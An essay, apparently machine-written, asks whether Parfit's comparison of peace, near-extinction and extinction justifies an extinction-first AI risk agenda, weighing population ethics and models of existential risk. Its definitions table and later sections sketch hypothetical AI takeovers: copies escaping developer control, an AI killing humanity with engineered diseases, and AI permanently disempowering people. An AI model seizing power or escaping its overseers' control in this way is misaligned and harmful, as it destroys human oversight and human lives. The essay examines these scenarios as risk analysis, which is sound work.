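# Does the Special Badness of Human Extinction Justify an Extinction-Centered AI Risk Agenda?

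## Parfit's comparison and the argument for putting extinction first

Researchers, funders and campaigners who want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about how much of their effort should go to preventing human extinction. Some put it ahead of everything else AI might do, including disasters that would kill hundreds of millions. Much of the philosophical case for that ranking goes back to one page by Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who died in 2017. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes:

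1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Each outcome is worse than the one above it. Parfit asked which of the two gaps between them is bigger. He supposed most people would say the first gap, between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people. He thought the second gap, between that war and the death of everyone, was "very much greater".

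Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99 percent of today's population would still leave some 80 million people, whose descendants might live through the rest of that history. He expected two groups with little else in common to agree: classical utilitarians, because of the lost happiness, and people who care most about science, art and moral progress, because the highest achievements in these areas would have come in future centuries.

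Parfit was writing at a time of alarm about nuclear war. In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell had argued that such a war might make the Earth uninhabitable by destroying the ozone layer, and a year later the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed the nuclear winter hypothesis. A review in The New York Review of Books traces the idea from there to Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied under Parfit. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in ten from AI that escapes human control. Many readers came to see Parfit's thought experiment about nuclear war as a reason to work on AI.

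*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the reasoning that followed. Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, increasingly base their case on existential risks. Many of them name AI as the leading source of such risk this century. If the arguments about AI fail, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

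### The terms

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they use one word for several outcomes. *Levels of Doom*, a short online post, gives the example of "doom", which some people use to mean that everyone dies and others use to mean that humanity survives but no longer runs its own affairs. The table lists the basic terms, each with an imagined AI case.

| Term | Meaning | AI example |
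|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being dies and no human descendants remain | An AI system with goals its builders never intended releases several engineered diseases, then hunts down the survivors |
| Near-extinction | Most people die, but enough survive that humanity might recover | Terrorists design a virus with an AI model's help; it kills nine people in ten and never reaches some remote islands |
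| Existential catastrophe | Earth-originating intelligent life ends, or permanently and drastically loses its potential | An AI-run economy keeps everyone at subsistence for good (extinction would also count) |
| Recoverable catastrophe | A disaster, however deadly, after which humanity could regain its numbers, its knowledge and control over its future | AI-driven cyberattacks shut down the power grids of three continents; millions die before engineers restore them |
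| Disempowerment | Humanity loses the ability to shape its own future, whether or not people die | Governments and firms hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can take them back |
| AI takeover | AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them | Copies of a model slip out of their developer's control and gain command of armies and data centers |
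| Lock-in | An event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power stay in place for a very long time or forever | A dictator replaces soldiers and police with AI systems that never disobey |

The categories overlap. A takeover is one route to disempowerment, and it may or may not end in extinction. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about how lock-in could happen, takes "a long time" to mean centuries, millennia or more. Extinction is the most discussed existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the source of the standard definition of existential risk, lists three other classes. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects.

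In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define an existential outcome as the permanent loss of biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization, or meaningful human influence over events. Because any one of these losses is enough, the probability of extinction is only a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe. A death toll is a poor guide to whether an outcome is existential, since a large and healthy population could lose its influence permanently, while the few survivors of an enormous disaster might still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki also require strong evidence for predictions of extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so evidence that AI could wreck global institutions is not yet evidence that it could kill the last survivors.

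The line between extinction and near-extinction is less clear than it seems. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, able to feed themselves but unable to rebuild the population. This would not yet be extinction, but Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about existential risk would take any comfort from that, which seems right. It suggests that the last one percent matter in Parfit's comparison because they could rebuild humanity. If they could not, most of the difference in badness between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone would disappear.

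Permanence also matters in definitions of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) limits "strict" loss of control to harm that nobody can contain, notably extinction, and puts forms that people could eventually reverse in a separate, bounded class.

What counts as human extinction also depends on who counts as human. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, reasoning that a species could change itself beyond the biological definition of *Homo sapiens* without suffering a catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, allows that even replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. This question hardly arises for an asteroid strike, but it does for AI, because an AI that killed everyone might continue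 to exist afterwards.

### What the agenda consists of

An extinction-centered agenda sets priorities for research and funding, determines what laws and treaties should guard against, and includes a message to the public. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) covers all three in a few lines. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, ranks extinction above every other concern because other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". The sentence that states this ranking is also the public message. The policy that follows from it is an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

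Putting extinction first changes some practical priorities but not others. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, points out that a pause in AI development, or good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, would help against both extinction and totalitarian rule. But someone who puts extinction first has more reason to work on preventing AI-enabled biological weapons, and more reason to study AI systems with goals of their own than to study people who misuse AI. Hutchinson argues that human villains tend to have a use for other humans, while an AI with alien goals might not.

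The ranking also has a drawback, which the review in The New York Review of Books raises against Ord. It implies that people should worry relatively less about developments like climate change, which will do grave harm without wiping out humanity, and relatively more about speculative threats that might wipe it out.

In May 2023, a one-sentence public statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to that statement, accepts that recent progress may have made it more likely that a future AI will wipe out humanity. But it rejects putting extinction first, arguing that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent, and that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI could probably do sooner.

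Barnett and Scher (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization long associated with warnings about extinction. Despite its title, the agenda aims to guard against a wider set of dangers: loss of control, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in.

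Someone can support a public message about extinction without ranking extinction above other AI risks. According to *Levels of Doom*, many of the arguments for expecting extinction still hold as arguments about disempowerment if AI systems care just enough about people to keep them around. The post nevertheless favors keeping one public cause strictly about extinction, because not everyone thinks disempowerment is bad or avoidable.

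A funder could also reasonably do the reverse, putting extinction first in private but campaigning on concentration of power. Hutchinson observes that many people find extreme concentration of power more plausible than extinction, which makes it easier to build a coalition around.

### The argument in five premises

Few people who hold the whole agenda spell out how they get there from Parfit. A fair reconstruction would run like this:

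1. Extinction is far worse than near-extinction, because of the future it destroys.
2. The AI outcomes most to be feared are extinctions in that sense.
3. AI harms short of extinction are recoverable, or small by comparison.
4. A unit of effort therefore does most good when people aim it at extinction.
5. The public case for action on AI should be made in terms of extinction.

Parfit's page supports only premise 1. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad is careful to attribute the lesson that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important to "some followers of Parfit". Those followers may be right, but they need more than the comparison of the three outcomes to show it.

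Hutchinson gives the usual argument for premise 2, which is about what AI would do. Humanity is fairly resilient, even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people, so natural disasters will probably leave some survivors, whereas an AI that found people in its way might try to remove all of them. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply to Hutchinson's post, disputes both halves of the premise. He expects that humanity would survive in most cases where AI disempowers it, and that AI would spread to the stars regardless in nearly all of them. If he is right about either, premise 2 fails, but premise 1 is unaffected.

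If premise 3 is wrong, it is because Parfit's list is so short. The only disaster on it besides extinction is one that humanity might recover from. The list omits outcomes in which people survive but the future is lost anyway. Greaves describes several, such as pandemic survivors remaining at subsistence forever, or a totalitarian regime using advanced technology to control the entire world permanently, with most future people living badly. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison at length and later judges such failures to be of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. This is the natural reading of the comparison, because if the second gap is large due to the loss of the future, any other outcome that loses the future should be about as bad.

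A defender of premise 3 therefore has to explain why regimes and values are different. Hutchinson answers that the effects of human action tend to fade, often within years and nearly always over millennia, while death is permanent. This is a good argument about the past, but Hutchinson concedes that AI might weaken it, since many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died and advanced AI could conceivably make dictators immortal. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects this century to narrow the range of possible futures considerably, mostly through events other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

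Premise 4 moves from comparing outcomes to ranking efforts. Parfit took each outcome as given and did not say how likely it was or how much anyone could do about it. A ranking of efforts needs both, because the good that a grant or a law does is roughly the size of the loss multiplied by the change it makes in the chance of that loss. Bostrom shows how a large enough loss can seem to settle the ranking on its own. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, that makes about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point gives an expected gain of 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or 100 million. The multiplication is correct, but the size of the reduction is an assumption. A funder cannot tell from the size of the future whether a particular project would achieve that reduction, or whether the same money would buy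 a bigger cut in the risk of permanent dictatorship.

Bostrom concluded that people acting for humanity as a whole should follow a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which is to avoid every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, think even this rule is too narrow.

In a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord, a potentially enormous future does not make present efforts to reduce extinction risk enormously valuable. The model assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent per century, that equals the value of four centuries, and at 0.1 percent, nearly a thousand. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries' risks unchanged, the chance of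 surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is the product of the two, *fv*, which does not depend on *r*.

So eliminating this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, even though humanity could last a billion years in the model. Reducing the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

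The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never falls. If risk is high now but will soon fall very low, humanity can expect a long and fairly safe future once it survives this century, and efforts to reduce risk today could be worth vastly more. Thorstad considers this the best reply but doubts that the evidence supports it. Either way, premise 4 depends on a forecast of risk in later centuries, which Parfit did not offer.

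Premise 5 depends on how people respond to warnings, and Parfit's comparison is, if anything, a difficulty for the agenda here. He supposed that most people see the first gap as the greater one. If he was right, a public argument based on the second gap would start from a judgment that most of its audience does not share. Campaigners could still warn that audience about extinction, since eight billion deaths are reason enough to act, but they would not be persuading people by appealing to the lost future.

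## How much worse extinction is than near-extinction

Parfit's second gap consists of the additional deaths and the lost future. If 8 billion people are alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. Eighty million deaths is roughly the toll of the Second World War, but it is only one ninety-ninth of the deaths in the first gap. So if the second gap is larger, the difference has to come from the future that the survivors and their descendants would have had.

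Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another 10 million years, with a steady population of about 5 billion and an average lifespan of 100 years. Other writers have reached far higher totals by including space settlement or minds running on computers, but Sagan assumed only that people would continue living on Earth. If each life that never happens counts for as much as a death, then by his estimate the second gap is about 63,000 times as big as the first.

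That figure places the whole lost future in the second gap, which is right only if the survivors of the smaller war would certainly recover. If their chance of recovering is *p*, killing 99 percent of people already destroys a share 1 − *p* of the expected future, and that loss belongs to the first gap. With a future as big as Sagan's, the deaths barely affect the comparison, so the second gap is larger only if *p* is more than about one half. Even if the survivors would recover, how much their future adds to the second gap depends on what makes extinction bad.

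### If only the deaths count

On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths of the people who go through it. Nobody would be left to suffer from the absence of human beings, so the 500 trillion don't count, and the second gap is 80 million deaths. On the further-loss view, those deaths matter just as much, but the loss of everything that would have followed also matters.

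Both views condemn an AI system that kills everyone with engineered diseases, but they disagree about quiet extinctions. An AI adviser might persuade everyone on Earth, honestly and without pressure, to have no children, so that the last people die of old age about a century later. This need not be bad on the equivalence view, but on the further-loss view it may be nearly as bad as the engineered diseases. Killing everyone suddenly and painlessly would also involve no suffering, so an equivalence theorist can call it bad only by holding that death harms the person who dies. Most people accept this, and Handfield defends it against Epicurus in *A good exit*, arguing that death can deprive someone of good years whether or not they are around to notice.

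One argument for the equivalence view starts from the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who accepted this idea, concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going. On this account, morality is person-affecting, meaning it concerns what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway. The trillions who might be born later are not particular people until they are conceived.

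Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist have no interests that a principle could harm, so they have no grounds for rejecting one. On this view, extinction would be wrong because of what it did to living people against their will. But this is a claim about what makes an act wrong, while Parfit was comparing how bad three outcomes are. A contractualist could accept his ranking and still deny that the lost future is what makes killing everyone wrong.

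Equivalence theorists can still rank extinction as the worst possible disaster because it would kill the most people. They can add that knowing nobody will come after them might make the last people suffer in a way that victims of other catastrophes do not. But these reasons give extinction very little priority over near-extinction. If only deaths count, a 10.2 percent chance of losing 99 percent of humanity is worse than a 10 percent chance of losing all of it. Someone who held this view would have reason to worry more about near-extinction if they thought it even slightly more likely.

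The equivalence view has problems of its own. Handfield points out that person-affecting reasons are notoriously insensitive to suffering in future generations. If the people in a miserable future generation would otherwise never exist, it is hard to say whom their creation wrongs, yet almost everyone thinks it would be bad to create them. Anyone who counts future misery but not future happiness needs to explain the asymmetry.

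Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also gives a simpler reason to doubt that deaths alone explain how bad extinction would be. Billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that other people will survive them.

### What else extinction might destroy

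On the total view in population ethics, that matters because the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in every life ever lived. Each happy life that never begins is a loss, so 500 trillion of them would be an enormous one. On this view, the second gap grows in proportion to the expected number of future people and how well they live.

The total view has well-known difficulties. It implies that for any large population of flourishing people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. It also makes the second gap depend on whether future lives will be good. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether the good in all of future history would outweigh the bad, and answered only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen compares this with more pessimistic views.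 David Benatar argues that the suffering in human lives makes it wrong to start them, and others think that, given how humans treat animals, our disappearance would be little loss to the rest of the living world. If they are right, the loss of future lives counts in favor of extinction, and if enough lives would be lost, the second gap could be negative.

People who reject the total view can still think that extinction destroys more than the people it kills. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that extinction would interrupt something unfinished. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, but people took only about 350 years to get from discovering cells to editing genes. Extinction now would cut off a development that has only recently sped up. Knutzen thinks the reasons to continue must come from goods such as knowledge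 and beauty, which make life worth living. Feeding the hungry is more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it is no reason to keep the species going, since without people nobody would be hungry. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to keep going.

Another explanation appeals to conservation. Samuel Scheffler holds that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that much of what people value, from friendship to music, would vanish along with humanity. Johann Frick holds that humanity itself is valuable and that people have reason to preserve it. Knutzen notes that Scheffler's account favors keeping what people are already attached to and, on its own, gives no weight to progress. Someone who wanted human culture to continue exactly as it is could accept Scheffler's account.

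On either account, the second gap could be much larger than the 80 million additional deaths suggest. A war that killed 99 percent of people would set science back by centuries and destroy much of what people care about, but it would leave survivors to carry on. However, neither account supports multiplying by 500 trillion. The structure of DNA can be discovered for the first time only once, however many people live, and a larger future population does not make humanity more worth conserving.

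| View | What the last 80 million deaths add | Second gap compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | The deaths, and any extra suffering of the last people | About one ninety-ninth, or slightly more |
| Contractualism | More living people wronged, but no complaint from people who never exist | Gives no figure, since the theory concerns wrongness |
| Total view, with Sagan's future | The deaths and 500 trillion lost lives | About 63,000 times as large |
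| Unfinished projects | The deaths and the end of long human undertakings | Possibly larger, but not in proportion to future population |
| Conservation | The deaths and the loss of humanity and what people value in it | Possibly larger, but not in proportion to future population |
| Pessimism about future lives | The deaths, minus the future suffering that extinction prevents | Possibly negative |

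Handfield raises a further difficulty for treating extinction as a unique kind of loss. The universe will support life only for a finite time, so the alternative to extinction now is extinction later. Some generation will have to be the last and see its projects come to nothing. Its members have strong reasons to delay this, but those reasons are mostly about their own attachments, and any other last generation would share them. This is a good argument against thinking of extinction as the loss of an endless future, but it is much weaker against the total view, because dying out 10 million years early would still mean 500 trillion fewer lives.

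### How much future humanity can expect

Sagan's figure is based on humanity surviving for 10 million years. If each century carries some risk of extinction, the expected future is shorter and the second gap is smaller. In the simple model from *High risk, low reward*, a constant risk of 20 percent per century leaves an expected four centuries, or 32 billion lives if the population is 8 billion and each person lives for 100 years. The second gap is still about four times the first, so Parfit's ranking still holds, but "very much greater" is hard to justify. At a risk of 0.1 percent per century, the second gap is about a thousand times the first.

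This affects how much work against extinction can achieve. In the same model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* whatever the level of risk *r*, because a higher risk means a larger absolute reduction but a shorter expected future. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points, and surviving is worth 5*v* (this century plus four more in expectation). Halving a 2 percent risk raises the chance by only one point, but surviving is worth 50*v*. Either way, the gain is 0.5*v*, or half a century's value.

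So higher estimates of risk don't raise the value of reducing it by a given fraction, and they lower the value of reducing it by a given number of percentage points. Taking one point off a 20 percent risk gains 0.05*v*, while taking one point off a 2 percent risk gains 0.5*v*. Thorstad argues against believing both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, as many longtermists do.

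One objection is that later centuries could be far better than this one. *High risk, low reward* allows for this, but such growth can make the stakes astronomical mostly for people who think the risk is low. At a risk of 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that pass, 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number, and 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction at a fixed speed. At a risk of 0.2 percent, the same proportional cut is worth 50*v*, about 50,000*v* and about 75 million *v*, respectively.

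Longer-lasting protection doesn't make the combination work either. If the risk starts at 20 percent per century, a reform that cut it by a tenth in every century from now on would gain five ninths of a century. Even a 90 percent cut would gain only 45 centuries.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's calculation that reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. This seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require making every century about a hundred thousand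 times safer.

Other dangers also lower the value of reducing any one of them. Thorstad reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by one percent. Under their most favorable assumption about how common such catastrophes are, each year of life saved costs between 12 cents and $5. If the total risk from all sources is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because something else may well kill the people who are saved. The best global health charities save a year of life for around $100.

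### The time of perils

These results all assume that the risk never falls. Suppose instead that this century carries risk *r* and every later century a much lower risk *l*. Surviving this century then yields *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *l*)/*l* for those that follow, for a total of *v*/*l*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, so the gain is *frv*/*l*, which now depends on *r*.

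With *f* at 10 percent, *r* at 20 percent and *l* at 0.01 percent, the gain rises from 0.1*v* to 200*v*, because the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth ten thousand centuries. At 8 billion lives per century, reducing this century's risk by one trillionth would save 16 lives in expectation with these values of *r* and *l*, compared with less than a hundredth of a life under constant risk.

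This is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of Sagan's. On this hypothesis, humanity is passing through a short period of unusual danger, after which it will be safe for a very long time. People who think the present risk is high need something like this hypothesis, in a demanding form, to argue that the stakes are also astronomical. The table gives the value of the same 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming risk stays at 20 percent until the dangerous period ends.

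| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

*High risk, low reward* illustrates why the length of a period of risk matters so much. If you have a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if you survive, you should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. If you face the same chance every day for a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, so you might as well enjoy yourself.

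The usual explanation for high present risk is that technology has advanced faster than people's ability to manage it. Future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so this explanation alone suggests that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to bring it down. Thorstad finds this answer underdeveloped, and tries to work out how much particular kinds of wisdom could achieve. If nations acted as one, for instance, each would count deaths outside its borders as its own. For a country with 5 percent of the world's population, this would make reducing extinction risk at most twenty times as important as it is now, and for India and China, with more than 15 percent each, at most about seven times. That would be a big improvement, but the time of perils hypothesis requires a much bigger one.

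Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best. As societies get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive risk toward zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can also create dangers. Ord himself opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because someone could use them to send an asteroid toward Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. Each country would rather let others pay for a global benefit like this, and the people most worried about extinction complain that hardly anyone pays for it now.

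Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century, against one in six for existential risk as a whole, so this protection would hardly reduce the total. An AI system able to take over the Earth could probably take over a small colony on Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably millennia away, and at a risk of 20 percent per century, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen before then.

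### Whether AI would end the danger

*High risk, low reward* sets AI aside in a footnote, on the grounds that the questions are too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large omission because, for many people who worry about extinction, AI is both the main reason to think that risk is high now and the main reason to think it will fall. Carl Shulman, quoted at length in *Time of perils*, an entry in an online reference work, thinks it quite likely that the risk of extinction will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Among his reasons are that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters, and that AI systems with the goals their builders intended will block dangerous AI systems.

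*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, explains why AI might not fit a model of constant risk. A nuclear war could happen in any year that countries have the weapons, so the danger adds up over time, but humanity goes through the transition to superintelligent AI only once. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it poses no danger. Treating AI as a new, independent risk every century therefore exaggerates the chance that it will eventually kill everyone.

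This is a good point about AI, but it isn't enough to make the stakes astronomical. Ord estimates the risk at one in ten for AI and one in six for everything together. If the AI risk disappears for good after this century while the others stay, the remaining risk is about one in 15 per century. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth would then gain about 0.15*v*, hardly more than the 0.1*v* that Thorstad's model gives for cutting the whole risk by a tenth. The stakes are astronomical only if AI also ends the other risks.

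*Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts this and suggests that a benign superintelligence without rivals might do it. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, lists what this would require. The AI would have to be capable of preventing engineered pandemics and wars between great powers, stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, keep its goals indefinitely and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Some of this might take more surveillance than people would tolerate. An AI powerful enough to guarantee humanity's survival forever might also be powerful enough to fix its values forever, which defenders of this argument would have to count as a separate risk.

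Bernard breaks the full argument, from high risk now to an overwhelmingly valuable future, into 18 premises. If all were necessary and independent, and each had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038 percent. At 75 percent each, it would be 0.56 percent. Bernard offers these numbers only as an illustration, and they are probably too low. The premises are not independent, since an AI that could prevent other catastrophes could more easily stop a rival AI, and some, such as the claim that digital minds will have good lives, matter only for the very largest futures.

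*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called the estimate a subjective judgment but was fairly confident that 0.5 percent was too low.

The value of reducing risk depends heavily on this probability. Suppose there is some chance that risk will fall to 0.01 percent per century after this one, and that otherwise it will stay at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20*v* if the chance is 10 percent, 10*v* if it is 5 percent, and 1.2*v* at Bernard's 0.56 percent. At 0.00038 percent, the possibility of such a fall adds almost nothing to the original 0.1*v*. For someone who maximizes expected value, a few percent chance of the time of perils is therefore enough to make reducing risk very valuable. This is the best reply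 to Thorstad, but it means that most of the value of preventing extinction comes from a scenario that will probably not happen. Bernard notes that people who are wary of staking everything on small probabilities may not want to follow the calculation that far.

Readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online post in which Thorstad set out the argument in 2022, tried to judge whether a few percent is a reasonable probability for the time of perils hypothesis without relying on forecasts about AI. One reader argued that risk must have been low for most of history, or humanity would not be here. On this view, the surprising claim is that risk is high now, and anyone who accepts that has already accepted most of what is surprising about the hypothesis. Another replied that risk could easily keep rising, or rise and fall over long periods, and that many such patterns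 would leave it high for a long time. The first reader agreed that failing to consider long swings was a large omission, but still thought that such general considerations could not make the hypothesis wildly improbable.

Another objection in the same discussion was to the assumption that risk never falls below some fixed level. Even at 0.01 percent per century, humanity would almost certainly not last 10 billion years, which the reader found absurd. A civilization of 10<sup>20</sup> people should be harder to wipe out than one of 10<sup>10</sup>, and parts of it might eventually be too far apart for any one disaster to reach them all. Thorstad answered that a lasting chance of survival requires risk to fall at least exponentially, and at a high enough rate, and asked for explicit models of how that would happen. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended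 the model to risks that vary over time, protections that last for different periods and new patterns of growth in value. Such models can show how much depends on each assumption, but estimating the probability that risk will fall still requires a forecast of what advanced AI will do.

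## Whether AI that kills everyone would end the future

The nuclear war in Parfit's third outcome kills everyone. Unless another intelligent species evolved later, Earth would have no more science or art, which is why the difference between the second and third outcomes can include the value of the whole future. But an AI system that killed everyone would still be running afterward. It would control the Earth and might settle the galaxy, so there would be a long future, though perhaps a worthless one.

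Premise 2 of the argument for putting extinction first is that the AI outcomes we should fear most are extinctions of the kind Parfit described, in which everyone dies and the future is lost too. But AI could cause either of these losses without the other.

| | The long-term future goes well | The long-term future goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | People take decades to learn how to build AI safely, then share the galaxy with conscious AI systems whose lives also go well | AI systems take over for good, keep 80 million people comfortable in a closed habitat and use everything else for something worthless |
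| Humans die | AI systems kill everyone, but they are conscious and build a civilization that flourishes for billions of years | An unconscious AI system kills everyone and fills the galaxy with machinery that nobody will ever enjoy |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts the bottom right-hand case. Soares illustrates this case with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement. An AI burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, tears stars apart and builds endless puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are very complex, but they have no audience, and the AI never feels anything.

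*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online post, describes how people might survive but lose control of the future. Once AI systems have an overwhelming advantage, keeping humanity alive would take very little of their resources. Training on human writing might make them care about humanity about as much as we would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most of us wouldn't want to wipe out. Humanity would then live on whatever resources the AI systems chose to give it.

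In Parfit's war, the last 80 million people matter so much because they could rebuild. An AI takeover might instead kill 99 percent of people and leave the survivors in the closed habitat. If the habitat lasted for Sagan's 10 million years, some 8 trillion people would live there, so killing the survivors would still destroy far more than 80 million lives. But 8 trillion is less than 2 percent of the 500 trillion people Sagan expected on Earth alone. Unless the AI used the rest of the future for something valuable, most of the loss would have come when it took control, while 80 million people were still alive.

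### Who counts as human

Whether the two cases in the bottom row are extinctions depends on the meaning of "human". Bostrom uses the term broadly, to cover all Earth-originating intelligent life. In that sense, humanity arguably survives in both cases, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. The galaxy of useless machinery would still be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, but the flourishing AI civilization might not be one.

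In their joint work on longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. The unconscious AI presumably doesn't count as human under this definition. The conscious civilization does if a system that killed its makers counts as their descendant, which the definition leaves open. If only *Homo sapiens* counts as human, humanity goes extinct in both cases.

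Two people can therefore agree that preventing human extinction comes first while one hopes for an outcome the other dreads. Some prominent technologists have sounded unconcerned about AI replacing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone, given that humans had predecessors too. They also quote a New York Times report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over future digital life.

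### Whether AI successors would be worth having

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend a cautious version of the idea. They think that if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly making extinction unavoidable, people should build humanoid robots to carry on. Each robot could learn one person's memories, voice, tastes and character, and an algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on. The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of the value that extinction destroys, because they could treat one another well and keep human culture going. The robots might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until conscious beings existed again.

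Lavazza and Vilaça briefly extend this to an AI that destroys humanity. Since humans would have created and educated it, it might count as a "super-successor" that carried forward much of what people had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and later had both good and bad descendants.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that AI successors without conscious experience would be worth much. He asks how many people would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they would write a great novel or acquire encyclopedic knowledge. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make ever greater advances in science and culture with no conscious observer.

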